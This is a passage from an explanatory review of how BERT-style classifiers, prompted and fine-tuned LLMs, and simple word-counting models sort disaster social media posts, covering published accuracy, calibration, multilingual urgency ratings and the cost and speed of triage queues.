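### Language models fine-tuned on past disasters

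BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, largely solves the problem with "dead". It learned from a very large amount of ordinary text by predicting hidden words from the words on both sides. It represents each word as a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words, so "dead" gets different numbers after "phones" than after "3 people".

Researchers then fine-tune the model by continuing its training on a narrower task. They add a small final layer that produces one score per category, then train the model on labelled tweets from past disasters, such as those in HumAID. Because the model has already learned general patterns of the language, the labelled tweets mainly teach it the categories. It might therefore treat "water at second floor" much like a tweet about people on a roof, even if the phrase never appeared in training. BERTweet is a version trained on tweets, and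 TwHIN-BERT is a multilingual version trained on 7 billion of them.

A system like this is ready before the disaster starts and needs no volunteers. But its categories are fixed, so an operations centre that wanted to separate rescue requests from requests for food would have to label new examples and train it again. Its accuracy may also still drop on new disasters, which is why AIDR's designers started afresh each time.

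### Large language models with written instructions

An LLM generates text in response to text, so an agency can describe its categories in words. The method is called zero-shot if the instructions include no examples and few-shot if they include a handful.

Molek, Venable and colleagues (2026), in *Edge-Deployable LLMs for Classification and Value-of-Information Ranking of Disaster-Related Tweets*, used a typical zero-shot instruction. It contains a definition of humanitarian aid, the names and definitions of ten categories, the tweet, and an order to pick one category. It ends with a fixed answer format that has one field for the reasoning and one for the category. The researchers took the guidance from the instructions HumAID's human workers had received. An agency interested in rescue could write something much shorter:

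> Put the post into one category.
> Rescue request: someone appears to be in danger and unable to leave, even if nobody asks for help.
> Damage report: buildings, roads or services are damaged, and nobody appears to be in danger.
> Other: everything else.
> If you cannot tell, answer "unsure". Give one sentence of reasoning, then the category.

A few-shot version would add sample posts with the right answers, ideally including one whose writer doesn't ask for anything.

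The words "even if nobody asks for help" matter a great deal for the Elm Street post. The definitions that Molek and colleagues used are less clear about where such a post belongs. Their urgent needs category includes evacuation, but their category for injured or dead people also includes trapped people. An LLM could reasonably choose either, and a test would count one answer as wrong. Changing the definition for an LLM takes a minute, whereas a BERT classifier would need new training examples.

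The exact wording of the instructions given to a language model may matter less than expected. In *LLM-guided Semi-Supervised Approaches for Social Media Crisis Data Classification*, Ativo, Tran and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, three instructions ranging from simple category definitions to detailed descriptions. The average F1 stayed between 0.601 and 0.613, and the simplest version scored highest. An earlier comparison that they cite found that adding examples did not consistently help either. However, an average over ten categories can hide a large change in one rare category, so an agency should still test its definition of a rescue request.

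The model returns its answer as text, and a program has to extract the category from it. This step can fail. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model that Ativo and colleagues also tried, sometimes returned categories that were not on the list.

### Fine-tuned LLMs, and LLMs that label for smaller models

Researchers can also fine-tune an LLM on labelled posts. In *CrisisSense-LLM*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2024; journal version May 2026) did this with Llama 2, whose weights Meta published in 2023. They turned each of more than 60,000 labelled tweets into four training questions. The first three asked for the type of event, whether the tweet was useful for humanitarian aid, and which of 16 kinds of humanitarian information it contained, and the fourth asked for all three at once. For the Elm Street post, a good answer to the fourth would be "flood", "true" and "requests or needs".

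Adjusting every number in an LLM takes a lot of computing power, so the researchers also tried a cheaper method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). It leaves each large table of numbers W unchanged and adds the product of two narrow tables:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 32, B and A together hold about 262,000, or 1.6% as many, and only these change during training.

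Fine-tuning partly taught the model to answer in the required format. Before fine-tuning, the basic version of Llama 2 replied with irrelevant text such as program code, and the chat version gave usable answers but mostly ignored the format. This helps to explain why the share of tweets with all three labels right rose from 4% for the chat version to 64% after fine-tuning. The gap is therefore weak evidence of how current LLMs would do without fine-tuning. Too much training was harmful, and after two and a half passes through the data most of the LoRA versions gave only invalid answers. Texas A&M University's *Researchers develop AI tool to improve crisis communication* (2026), a press article from November, describes the system as still under development and not yet used in an active disaster.

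An LLM can also label training tweets, a job that AIDR gave to volunteers. Ativo and colleagues used ten disasters from HumAID and kept human labels for between 5 and 50 tweets per category. GPT-4o labelled the remaining training tweets. In the better of their two methods, a pair of BERTweet classifiers then learned from both sets of labels and from each other's predictions. With five human labels per category, this raised the average F1 from 0.42 to 0.61. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o's labels with the predictions of a BERTweet model trained on the few human labels, the average F1 was only 0.40, so the improvement came from the LLM's labels. With 50 human labels per category, a simpler method without an LLM did slightly better.

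The result is a small classifier that can process a whole stream without calling the LLM for each post. But it will tend to repeat the LLM's errors, and urgent requests were among GPT-4o's weakest categories. Training also can't start until there are a few thousand posts from the new disaster.

### Small models on a laptop

Floods and earthquakes often cut internet connections, and most of the largest LLMs run in distant data centres. Molek and colleagues therefore tested seven small models on a laptop with 8 gigabytes of graphics memory. The models have roughly 2 to 8 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The researchers stored these numbers in compressed form and did not fine-tune the models.

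After categorising a post, the system can estimate how much useful information the post contains. The scoring follows ETHANE, a reporting scheme used by the British emergency services that covers exact location, type of incident, hazards, access, number of casualties and the emergency services needed. For each category the researchers wrote six questions, and a post gets one point for each answer it explicitly contains. The table applies the questions about urgent needs to the Elm Street post.

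| Question | Answer in the post |
|---|---|
| Where is help needed? | Stated |
| What kind of incident caused the need? | Arguable: water, but no mention of a flood |
| What hazards could stop aid workers? | Not stated |
| How can they reach or leave the area? | Not stated |
| What is needed? | Not stated |
| How many people need help? | Stated |

The post scores 2, or 3 with a generous reading. The researchers tested cut-offs of 3 and 4, so a person might never see it, even though it contains an address and the number of people there. Of 1,651 real tweets that human workers had labelled as urgent needs, 1,047 scored 0 or 1, only 18 scored 4, and none scored higher.

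The researchers acknowledge that the six questions should probably not count equally, since responders may be unable to act without a location. An agency could add a rule that sends any post with an exact address to a person, whatever its total score. Nobody has yet shown that posts with high scores are more actionable. The small models were compared on this task with GPT-4o rather than with human readers. GPT-4o's answers matched those of one of the researchers on 356 of 360 questions about 60 tweets.

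### What a confidence score means

A classifier with several categories first gives each one a raw score. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, by raising e to each score and dividing each result by the total. Suppose the Elm Street post gets 2.0 for "rescue request", 1.5 for "casualties" and 0 for "other". The results are 7.39, 4.48 and 1, which sum to 12.87, so the shares are 57%, 35% and 8%. The classifier picks "rescue request" with a confidence of 57%.

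The formula doesn't guarantee that 57% of such answers are right, although the number looks like a probability. A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. Researchers often measure this with the expected calibration error. They group the answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a classifier is 95% confident about 60 posts and right on 48 of them (80%), and 60% confident about 40 others and right on 22 (55%). The error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

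Ativo and colleagues measured the same calibration error for BERTweet trained on all the labelled tweets. With five labels per category, the methods they compared had calibration errors between 0.13 and 0.41, and the most accurate method was not the best calibrated. When they trained BERTweet on 50 labels per category instead of 5, with no other help, its F1 rose from 0.42 to 0.61, but its calibration error also rose, from 0.21 to 0.26.

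A classifier's calibration, like its precision, depends on the base rate. Suppose half of the training posts were rescue requests and, in data with that mix, 80% of the posts scored at 80% are requests, so the odds that such a post is a request are 4:1. If only 2% of the posts in a real stream are requests, the odds before reading a post fall from 1:1 to 1:49. A score of 80% then corresponds to odds of 4:49, or a probability of about 8%.

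LLMs add a further difficulty because they return a label such as "rescue request" without a score. The operator can ask for a percentage, but the model generates that as text too. Some systems also show the probability the model assigned to each word. The operator needs to check either number against real outcomes before relying on it. Ativo and colleagues do not report a calibration error for GPT-4o.

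### Graded relevance

A classifier's confidence that a post is relevant does not measure how important the post is. A classifier can be 99% sure that a post about a flooded cellar is relevant and only 57% sure about the Elm Street post, so sorting by confidence would put the cellar first even if the Elm Street post is more important.

In *Towards Fine-grained Relevance Scoring of Social Media Posts in Disaster Response*, Hanny, Kramer and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how relevant a post is. They used 4,574 posts with location data from five disasters. People had labelled each post as unrelated, related but not relevant, or relevant. The researchers converted these labels to 0, 0.5 and 1 and trained a model to predict a number on that scale. The model's inputs were the share a text classifier assigned to each label, the disaster's type and location, and the post's distance from the disaster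 in kilometres and hours.

They converted each distance d into a score with a curve that falls quickly at first and then more slowly:

f(d) = a × e^(−(b × d)^c)

The constants a, b and c come from the training posts. The curve fitted the decline in relevance over time well, explaining about 75% of the variation in the averages of small groups of posts. It fitted the effect of distance less well, explaining only about 30%, partly because people post about disasters from far away.

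Graded scores are useful for shortening a list. Of the 915 test posts, the ordinary classifier put 188 in the top class, while the graded model gave only 96 a score of 0.9 or more. It isn't clear that these were the 96 most useful posts, because the human labels had only three levels and nobody could check whether a post scored at 0.92 was more useful than one at 0.83. When rounded back to three levels, the graded scores matched the human labels slightly less often than the classifier's answers did.

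One of the posts that scored 0.92 claimed that the dam in Wuppertal had collapsed, apparently repeating the false rumour from the 2021 flood. The score measures how relevant a post is, not whether it is true.

### Finding the place

Hanny and colleagues' method needs location data, which the Elm Street post lacks, so a system must find the place in the text. It first recognises the words that name a place, then works out where that place is on the map.

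Older tools for the first stage, such as the widely used spaCy, mark each word as part of a place name or not. LLMs can do the same when instructed to list every place exactly as the writer spelled it. *Extracting Disaster Impacts and Impact Related Locations in Social Media Posts* (Hameed, Ranathunga and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on disaster tweets. SpaCy reached an F1 of 0.81, and Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, reached about 0.85.

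The LLM sometimes listed places that were not in the tweet or counted a place too many times. The researchers used a simple program to delete any place that did not appear in the tweet and to correct the counts. With the basic zero-shot instruction, this raised precision from 0.66 to 0.78 and left recall at 0.92. An agency should probably always include such a check because it needs few resources, although it can't detect when the LLM has misunderstood a real place name.

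Posts often name places that were not damaged. One tweet about an earthquake in Pakistan reported a damaged canal embankment at Jatlaan, and also named the dam that feeds the canal and the province it irrigates. Hameed and colleagues labelled 1,461 tweets and found that only 1,831 of the 2,649 places in them had been hit. When they fine-tuned a small LLM to pick out only those places, its F1 score was 0.74, almost the same as before fine-tuning. It also sometimes returned only part of a name. If it returned "Elm St" without the 14 for the Elm Street post, the answer would be nearly right in a test, but a boat crew would have to search the whole street.

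The second stage is even harder for this post because many towns have an Elm Street. A system could consider only streets in the flooded area, or use the town in the writer's profile, but profiles are often out of date or wrong. If two flooded towns have an Elm Street, someone must find out which one the writer means while the phones are dead.

### Using images

A photograph of water against a balcony could confirm the Elm Street post or help to locate it. A model can write a description of each picture, which a program can then search or classify like any other text. Alternatively, a model such as OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on pictures paired with captions, can turn both pictures and sentences into lists of numbers. A picture's list is close to that of a sentence that describes it, so a program can find pictures that match "people trapped by floodwater" without training on disaster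 images. *Zero-Shot Social Media Crisis Classification* (Schwarz, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that combines text and images without training.

Xiao and colleagues used both techniques on aerial photographs rather than pictures from posts. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash captioned 3,507 photographs of the Houston area, and CLIP matched photographs to queries. Their system combined these with tweets, rainfall data and calls to the city's 311 service line to estimate flooding and damage for each postal district.

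The main difficulty was that aircraft often photograph an area after the water has gone down, so a program that averaged the sources could wrongly classify a street as never flooded. The researchers therefore instructed the LLM to use posts and calls to estimate the flood's peak extent, and photographs to assess lasting damage to buildings. A rescue coordinator would need a different rule, because helping the three people on Elm Street depends on where the water is now.

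## How accurate are automatic systems on the posts that matter?

In the largest public contest for sorting disaster posts, the best entry in the final year found about a third of the labelled rescue requests, and seven out of eight posts it marked as rescue requests were something else. In later tests, F1 scores on urgent posts ranged from below 0.4 to almost 0.9. Differences between the tests probably account for much of that range, so a score means little without some knowledge of the posts tested.

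### The TREC Incident Streams contest

The contest, Incident Streams, ran from 2018 to 2021 as part of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of tests for search and text-processing systems organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In each round, the organisers gave research groups labelled tweets from past crises and unlabelled tweets from new ones. The groups' programs then assigned each new tweet one or more of 25 information types and a priority score between 0 and 1. In *Incident Streams 2021 off the Deep End*, Buntain, McCreadie and Soboroff report a final total of 136,263 labelled tweets from 98 events, including shootings, gas leaks, floods, storms and wildfires.

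Six of the types counted as actionable: requests for search and rescue, requests for goods or services, calls for people to move or evacuate, emerging threats, new incidents that responders must deal with, and available services. The organisers chose them because assessors had given them the highest average priority, not because responders had acted on such tweets. In the first two years, about 10% of the filtered tweets contained actionable, high-priority information. Rescue requests were always much rarer.

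Nobody could label every tweet, since the organisers released almost 35,000 per event on average in 2021. They used a method called pooling to choose which ones people should read:

1. Each entry ranked an event's tweets by its confidence in each information type, and once more by priority.
2. The organisers took the top 10 tweets from every ranking, or the top 20 in a later round.
3. They merged these into one list per event, with the tweets that several entries had ranked highly near the top.
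4. An assessor worked down the list in blocks of 500 until the paid time ran out.

Assessors labelled about 2,555 tweets per event, roughly 7% of those released. If no entry ranked a rescue request near the top, nobody labelled it and no entry lost marks for missing it, so the measured recall is probably too high. When the organisers doubled the number of tweets they took from each ranking, scores fell in all 13 events they could compare, but the order of the entries hardly changed. The contest is therefore better evidence of which system is best than of how many requests that system would miss.

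Only one person judged each tweet, and usually the same person judged a whole event, because there was no money for a second assessor. The organisers therefore could not measure how often assessors agreed. The standard may also have changed. Assessors rated between 33% and 41% of relevant tweets as high or critical priority in 2021, compared with about 15% in earlier years. The organisers suspected that their new way of collecting tweets caused the increase, but they also considered that assessors might have become less strict about what counted as "critical".

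### The final-year scores

*UCD-CS at TREC 2021 Incident Streams Track* (Wang and Lillis, 2021) gives the results for all entries to the track. Across all 25 types of tweet, the best average F1 was 0.29 and the median was 0.26. Across the six actionable types, which matter most, the best was 0.28 but the median fell to 0.20.

Their own entry, from University College Dublin, got both of the best scores. Wang and Lillis fine-tuned three versions of DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, and gave each tweet every type that any of the three proposed, which favours recall. TREC's detailed results for that entry cover 55,843 tweets. The table shows the six actionable types, with weather reports for comparison.

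| Information type | Labelled tweets | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue requests | 106 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Requests for goods or services | 391 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Calls to move or evacuate | 1,197 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Emerging threats | 3,389 | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| New incidents | 1,115 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Available services | 2,009 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
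| Weather reports | 5,019 | 0.37 | 0.78 | 0.50 |

The search and rescue scores imply that the entry selected 261 tweets, of which 34 were rescue requests, and missed another 72 requests. At half a minute per tweet, a person could read the 261 in a little over two hours, whereas reading all 55,843 would take about 465 hours. Such a filter could help an agency that would otherwise read almost nothing, but relying on it alone would be dangerous.

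The Elm Street post might have been even more likely to be missed. *Incident Streams 2020*, by Buntain, McCreadie and Soboroff, defines a search and rescue request as one in which the user asks for a rescue, which the three people on Elm Street never do. Their post fits better under new incidents, for which the organisers give "people trapped" as an example, and the Dublin entry found only 12% of posts of that type.

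The results also varied greatly from one disaster to another, so an emergency agency can't know beforehand how well a system will do in its next one. One of the contest's measures compares the 100 tweets that a system ranks highest for an event with the best possible 100, and a perfect score is 1. The Dublin entry averaged 0.46. It scored 0.67 on a flood in Townsville, Australia, 0.36 on a flood in Maryland and 0.15 on a shooting in Brooklyn.

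The task is difficult partly because there are so few rescue requests to learn from. To make up for this, Wang and Lillis used GPT-Neo, an open language model, to write extra training tweets until every type had at least 1,000 examples. But the average F1 on the actionable types fell from 0.24 to 0.22. They suspected that many of the generated tweets did not match their labels, or added nothing to what DeBERTa had already learned from ordinary text.

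### LLMs in 2024

The contest ended before LLMs came into general use. In *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs on Crisis-Related Microblogs across Events, Information Types* (December 2024), Imran, Chen and colleagues tested six LLMs on 15,160 HumAID tweets from 19 disasters. Each model assigned each tweet to one of nine categories, given between zero and ten sample tweets per category.

GPT-4o did best of the six large language models, with an average F1 of 0.76 without being shown any examples. GPT-4 scored 0.75 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.66. The three open models, Mistral 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B, scored between 0.53 and 0.63. RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, had reached 0.78 after researchers fine-tuned it on other HumAID tweets.

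The averages hide large differences between categories. The table gives the F1 scores for the strongest and weakest of the three OpenAI models.

| Category | GPT-4o, no examples | GPT-4o, ten examples | GPT-3.5, no examples | GPT-3.5, ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests or urgent needs | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Displaced people | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Missing or found people | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
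| Injured or dead people | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Infrastructure damage | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Caution and advice | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Rescue, volunteering, donations | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Sympathy and support | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Not humanitarian | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0.77 |

Giving the models ten examples per category changed their performance on urgent requests in ways their overall scores did not reflect. GPT-4o improved considerably on these requests, although its overall F1 slipped from 0.76 to 0.74. GPT-3.5 got worse at them even though its overall score rose. GPT-4 barely changed (0.71 to 0.73), and Llama 3 fell from 0.34 to 0.21.

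These category scores need some caution because the paper contradicts itself. Its introduction puts all the GPT models below 0.60 on urgent requests, which does not match the detailed results. The nine GPT-4o scores without examples average 0.86, but the overall score, which should be roughly that average, is 0.76. The direction of the changes may be more reliable than the scores themselves.

Imran and colleagues report how urgent requests were misclassified, but not the precision and recall for that category. Without examples, GPT-4o put 24% of urgent requests into the category for rescue, volunteering and donations, so its recall was at most 76%. It tended to misread appeals for volunteers or donations as reports of work already under way. Misclassifying urgent requests might matter little if a person reads both categories, but it matters a lot if only the urgent category triggers an alert.

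Floods were the hardest kind of disaster for the GPT models. Their average F1 ranged from 0.55 to 0.70 for floods and from 0.63 to 0.76 for earthquakes, depending on the model and the number of examples. The data covered only four floods, so the result may reflect those particular events. The effect of typing errors was not statistically significant for either GPT-4o or Mistral, although Imran and colleagues, who ran the analysis, list such errors among the LLMs' weaknesses. Hashtags in the middle of a sentence caused more obvious problems.

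### Tests published in 2026

CrisisSense-LLM got all three labels right for 64% of its test tweets. That combined figure doesn't measure how many urgent requests the system would find. As of November 2026, it had not been used in a live disaster.

A much simpler program did surprisingly well in October 2026. *Lightweight Machine Learning for Classifying Disaster-Related Social Media Posts* (Jiang and Radenkovic, 2026) describes a classifier that weighs words and word pairs, much as AIDR did. The data were 87,455 English posts in 11 categories from CrisisBench, a collection that merges eight earlier data sets. The classifier learned from about 70,000 posts and was tested on 17,356 others.

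Jiang and Radenkovic's classifier categorised 83% of the test posts correctly, but a program that labelled every post "not humanitarian" would have been right about 59% of them. The average F1 across the 11 categories was 0.66. "Requests or needs" scored 0.88, second only to "not humanitarian", while missing and found people scored 0.47, displaced people 0.44 and response efforts 0.32. Jiang and Radenkovic compared their classifier with other simple programs but not with an LLM or human readers, and they don't report precision and recall separately for these categories.

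They also tested whether the gap between the scores of the classifier's top two categories predicted its errors. They sorted the posts into five equal groups by the size of that gap. The classifier labelled 50% of the posts correctly in the group with the smallest gaps and 99% in the group with the largest. Most of the errors were therefore among the posts with the smallest gaps. These figures average over all categories, though, so the missed requests were not necessarily among those posts.

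In November 2026, Molek and colleagues published results for seven small LLMs tested on about 77,000 HumAID tweets. Qwen3, with 8 billion parameters, led in nine of the ten categories. It scored 0.89 on injured or dead people but only 0.39 on urgent requests, where no other model did better. All seven models labelled too many tweets as urgent requests but missed comparatively few real ones. Gemma2, the smallest model, was the most extreme, with a recall of 0.82 and a precision of 0.09.

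HumAID contains 1,651 urgent requests, about one tweet in 47. Judging by its scores, Gemma2 selected roughly 15,000 tweets and found about 1,350 of the requests. A person reading only the selected tweets would read about 11 for each request found, instead of 47, but would miss about 300 requests.

Molek and colleagues also tested how well the small models reproduce GPT-4o's ETHANE scores, which count the useful details in a post. Gemma3 found 16 of the 18 urgent requests that GPT-4o had scored at 4, while flagging 97 tweets in all. With a cut-off of 3, it found 151 of 159 but flagged 642. The test used categories that people had already assigned. In real use a model would assign them, and its errors would carry over to the scoring step. If the first model found 82% of urgent requests and the second found 89% of the detailed ones among them, about 73% of the detailed urgent requests would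 get through both, assuming the models' errors were unrelated.

A word-counting program's score of 0.88 at finding people in need cannot be compared directly with a modern LLM's 0.39, because the two were tested on different tweets. The categories differ despite their similar names, since CrisisBench combines labels from several older schemes. Jiang and Radenkovic's program was also trained on thousands of labelled posts, while Molek's models were given none.

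The base rate also affects F1, because it affects precision. Gemma2 wrongly selected about 18% of the tweets that were not urgent requests, and its F1 was 0.16. If a fifth of the tweets had been urgent requests and Gemma2's error rates had been the same, its precision would have been 0.53 and its F1 0.65.

None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. The LLMs they tested either date from 2024 or earlier, or are small enough to run on a laptop. Larger and newer models may well do better, but these scores can't show by how much.

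### Old tweets and familiar disasters

Nearly all of these tests use old tweets. HumAID ends in 2019 and the Incident Streams collection in 2020. High scores on them show that a system can sort English-language tweets from those years, but an agency now needs to read several platforms, including some where people post videos with hardly any text.

Testing on old tweets may also make an LLM look better than it is. A model trained on much of the public web was probably trained on news reports about Hurricane Harvey, and possibly on the labelled tweets themselves, so a zero-shot test on a public data set may not be a test on unseen posts. The collections also leave out tweets that people deleted before anyone collected them. In 2021, the Incident Streams organisers gathered tweets from past events, in some cases years later, and people who have been rescued have a good reason to delete a public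 post with their home address.

A second problem is that researchers often mix the labelled posts from all disasters and set some aside at random for testing, so a system is trained and tested on the same disasters. If the classifier that gave "Elm" no weight had been trained on 50 other posts about the flooded Elm Street, it would have learned to associate the word with rescue requests and scored well on the post from number 14. That association would be useless in the next flood in another town.

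Jiang and Radenkovic found no identical posts in their training and test data, but posts from the same events appear in both, so they present their scores as evidence of performance on new posts, not on new disasters. Their specialised classifier for tropical cyclones raised the average F1 on cyclone posts from 0.53 to 0.55, but its training data also included posts from the nine storms it was tested on.

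RoBERTa scored 0.78 after training on thousands of labelled tweets from the same 19 disasters as the test, while GPT-4o scored 0.76 without any. GPT-4o might well have scored higher on a disaster that was new to both, but we can't tell from the published scores.

Testing on a held-out event avoids the problem because the system is not trained on posts from that disaster. The Incident Streams contest did this on a large scale, and its best average F1 was 0.29, compared with 0.66 for Jiang and Radenkovic's random split. The unfamiliar events probably explain part of the gap, but the contest was also harder because it used 25 types instead of 11 and a tweet could have several types, so it is impossible to say how much of the drop comes from the new events.

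Even the contest was not perfectly strict in its last year, because the organisers released some of the labels for the test events over the summer of 2021. This put early entries at a disadvantage. The entry that led on the most measures arrived later, on 18 October. If its makers used those labels, 0.29 is slightly too high.

In 2020 the organisers added tweets about COVID-19, a crisis unlike anything in their collection. Buntain and colleagues reported that systems also trained on tweets from ordinary disasters did better on these than the baselines. This suggests that labelled posts from old disasters are still somewhat useful in unfamiliar ones, although the proportions of the information types change.

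### Urgency in other languages

Most of the tests above use English, but people in danger write in whatever language they speak. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios*, Ticona and Anastasopoulos (2026) tested whether an LLM rates the same emergency as equally urgent in different languages. They used ChatGPT to write one-sentence scenarios about natural disasters and selected 100 that ranged from trivial to critical. They translated these into 29 other languages with Meta's NLLB-200 model, then used Llama 3.2, a small Meta model, to rate every version on a six-step scale from "not urgent" to "critical".

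One scenario described a major gas leak in a residential area that needed evacuation teams immediately. Llama 3.2 rated it critical in English and Indonesian, high in Spanish, medium in Chinese, low in Marathi and not urgent in Amharic. The model sometimes refused to answer or gave an answer that was not on the scale. It gave a usable rating to at least 80% of the scenarios in only 14 of the 30 languages.

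Ticona and Anastasopoulos also recruited two native speakers each of Spanish, Greek, Bengali and Hindi, all graduate students in the United States. Each person rated half of the scenarios in English and the other half in their native language. The researchers concluded that people's ratings stayed largely consistent across languages and that the model's ratings did not.

Examples like the gas leak show that the model's ratings were erratic, but it is less certain how consistent the people were. Nobody rated the same scenario in two languages, so any comparison between English and Hindi ratings also compares two different people. The paper's text also conflicts with its charts. A percentage quoted for people appears in the chart assigned to the model, and percentages quoted for the model appear in the chart for people. It is therefore unclear how large the difference between the model and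 people is.

Llama 3.2 is also a weak representative of LLMs. It officially supports only eight languages, which do not include Amharic or Marathi. The translations also introduce errors, so a scenario may have lost its urgency before it reached the model. A larger model trained on more languages would probably do better. But Ticona and Anastasopoulos concentrated on small open models because a local agency with a poor internet connection might actually run them.

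An agency could instead translate every post into English first. The researchers tested this step separately on texts about COVID-19 in 30 languages, scoring from 0 to 100 how closely the output matched a human translation. They treat anything below 20 as a substantial loss of information. NLLB-200 averaged 41 when translating into English and 32 when translating out of it, so it was better suited to translating the public's messages than an agency's warnings. Again, some languages scored far below the average. Dari, one of Afghanistan's two main languages, scored 6. Latin American Spanish scored 14, which is so low for a major language that the test may have been faulty.

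Automatic systems may also be less accurate on English written by people who normally use another language. All six LLMs that Imran and colleagues tested did better on tweets from disasters in English-speaking countries than on those from disasters elsewhere.

### Which tests involved people doing the same work?

Of these tests, only the urgency study had people and a model do the same task independently. It had no correct answers to compare them with, so it can show whether ratings change with the language but not whether people or the model rated more accurately.

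The other tests, from Incident Streams to the small laptop models, only measure agreement with existing labels. People supplied those labels, except in the ETHANE task, where GPT-4o did. No people took these tests for comparison, so the scores don't show whether a machine sorts posts better or worse than a volunteer would.

GPT-4o's agreement with the HumAID labels can't be compared directly with the agreement between HumAID workers. GPT-4o matched the HumAID label on 80% of tweets, whereas two workers gave the same label only 64% of the time on average. But the 80% covers only the tweets that remained after HumAID dropped the disputed ones, and a person would also match the label more often on those. A fair test would need new readers to label the same 15,160 tweets without seeing the existing labels.

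The missing human score matters even more for rescue requests. Suppose a second assessor had also marked 106 of the Incident Streams tweets as rescue requests and agreed with the first assessor on 53. The second assessor's F1 against the first's labels would be 0.5. The Dublin entry's 0.19 would still be poor, but its gap to human performance would be 0.31 instead of 0.81. Because each tweet has only one judgement, nobody can tell which gap is closer to the truth.

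## How much faster is automation, and what does it cost to run?

A classifier speeds up triage mainly by shortening the time posts wait for a reader. This might save a few minutes in a quiet hour, but it can save most of a day in a large flood. The program is cheap to run, and most of the cost of an automatic system is people's time. For posts from X, the data costs more than the computing.

### Where the time goes

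In the earlier example, a post went up at 20:00 and reached a decision-maker at 20:40. The table splits that delay into parts and adds the time before the post went up.

| Part of the delay | Minutes | What a classifier changes |
|---|---|---|
| Posting: someone decides to write | Unknown | Nothing |
| Collection | 2 | Nothing |
| Waiting for a reader | 23 | Removes most of it |
| Classification | 0.5 | Takes over the reader's half-minute |
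| Verification | 9.5 | Nothing directly |
| Handover | 5 | Little, unless software also sends the alert |

The longest delay could easily be the wait for people to post. Earle, Bowden and Guy found in *Twitter earthquake detection* (2011) that people begin to tweet within tens of seconds of feeling an earthquake. A family in a flood, however, may spend an hour trying the emergency number first.

Collection can also start late, as it did in Wuppertal. A program that collected posts all year, or started when a flood was forecast, would have saved three and a half hours there, even if people had then read every post.

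### How a queue grows

Suppose that 3,000 posts arrive each hour and that one person can read 180 an hour, or one every 20 seconds. The arrival rate is plausible, since the *Challenge Fund Project Overview* from GFDRR, a World Bank disaster fund, puts Twitter traffic during floods at thousands of messages an hour. The reading rate is a guess for someone who only sorts posts and doesn't check them.

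About 17 readers are then needed to keep up. Five readers get through 900 posts an hour, so the backlog grows by 2,100 an hour. After three hours it holds 6,300 posts, which is seven hours of work for the five of them. If they read in order of arrival, the wait for a new post is:

wait = hours since the start × (arrivals − reading capacity) ÷ reading capacity = 3 × 2,100 ÷ 900 = 7 hours

A post that arrives at the end of the first hour waits 2 hours and 20 minutes. The result is sensitive to the reading rate. At half a minute per post, the rate in the earlier examples, an agency would need 25 readers to keep up. With five, a post arriving at the end of the third hour would wait 12 hours.

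The five readers could start with the newest posts instead. They would see 30% of the posts almost as soon as they appeared and never reach the other 70% while the flood lasted. The average delay would look very short if it counted only the posts they read.

If a filter passes 2.2% of the posts, or 66 an hour, one reader can get through them in 22 minutes, and the seven-hour wait almost disappears. The 2.2% is another assumption, and a real agency would have to weigh a low pass rate against the requests the filter would miss.

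The queue may then move to verification. If 12 of the 66 posts look like genuine rescue requests and each takes ten minutes to verify by phone, the calls take two hours of work every hour. Together with the reading, that needs three people. An agency that buys a classifier and keeps one analyst may therefore still have a backlog of posts waiting to be verified.

### How fast the programs are

A stream of 3,000 posts an hour leaves 1.2 seconds for each post, a useful yardstick for published timings. These come from different tasks and machines. Jiang and Radenkovic timed their word-counting classifier on a laptop. *Integration of Large Language Models and Traditional Deep Learning* (2025) compares RoBERTa with LLMs on sentences from patients' records. *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026) gives median times for LLMs that its researchers fine-tuned to detect harmful German tweets.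 *Towards reliable multimodal disaster severity assessment through preference optimization* (2026) covers models that rate damage from a disaster tweet and its picture and explain the rating.

| System | Seconds per item | Items per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Word-counting classifier, disaster posts | Under 0.001 | Tens of millions |
| RoBERTa, sentences from patients' records | 0.003 | 1.3 million |
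| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), fine-tuned, same sentences | 0.2 | 18,000 |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters), given examples, same sentences | 1.6 | 2,300 |
| Fine-tuned LLMs, German tweets | 0.42 to 2.57 | 1,400 to 8,600 |
| Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, tweets with pictures | 3.9 to 7.0 | 510 to 920 |

The first two systems would clear an hour's posts in seconds. Jiang and Radenkovic sorted their 17,356 test posts in under 0.01 seconds. The text first had to be converted into numbers, which took about two seconds for 70,099 training posts. The larger LLMs are close to the limit or over it. An agency that ran the picture models one tweet at a time would need four to six copies to handle 3,000 posts with pictures an hour.

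Longer answers take considerably more time. On an 11-gigabyte gaming graphics card, the Nürnberg team's version of Phi-4 took 1.63 seconds when it returned only a category and 2.42 seconds when it also wrote out the label. Hardware can matter more than model size. A model with 128 billion parameters answered in 0.91 seconds on a data-centre card. The team's full system combines the votes of nine models, which takes 6 to 13 seconds if they run one after another.

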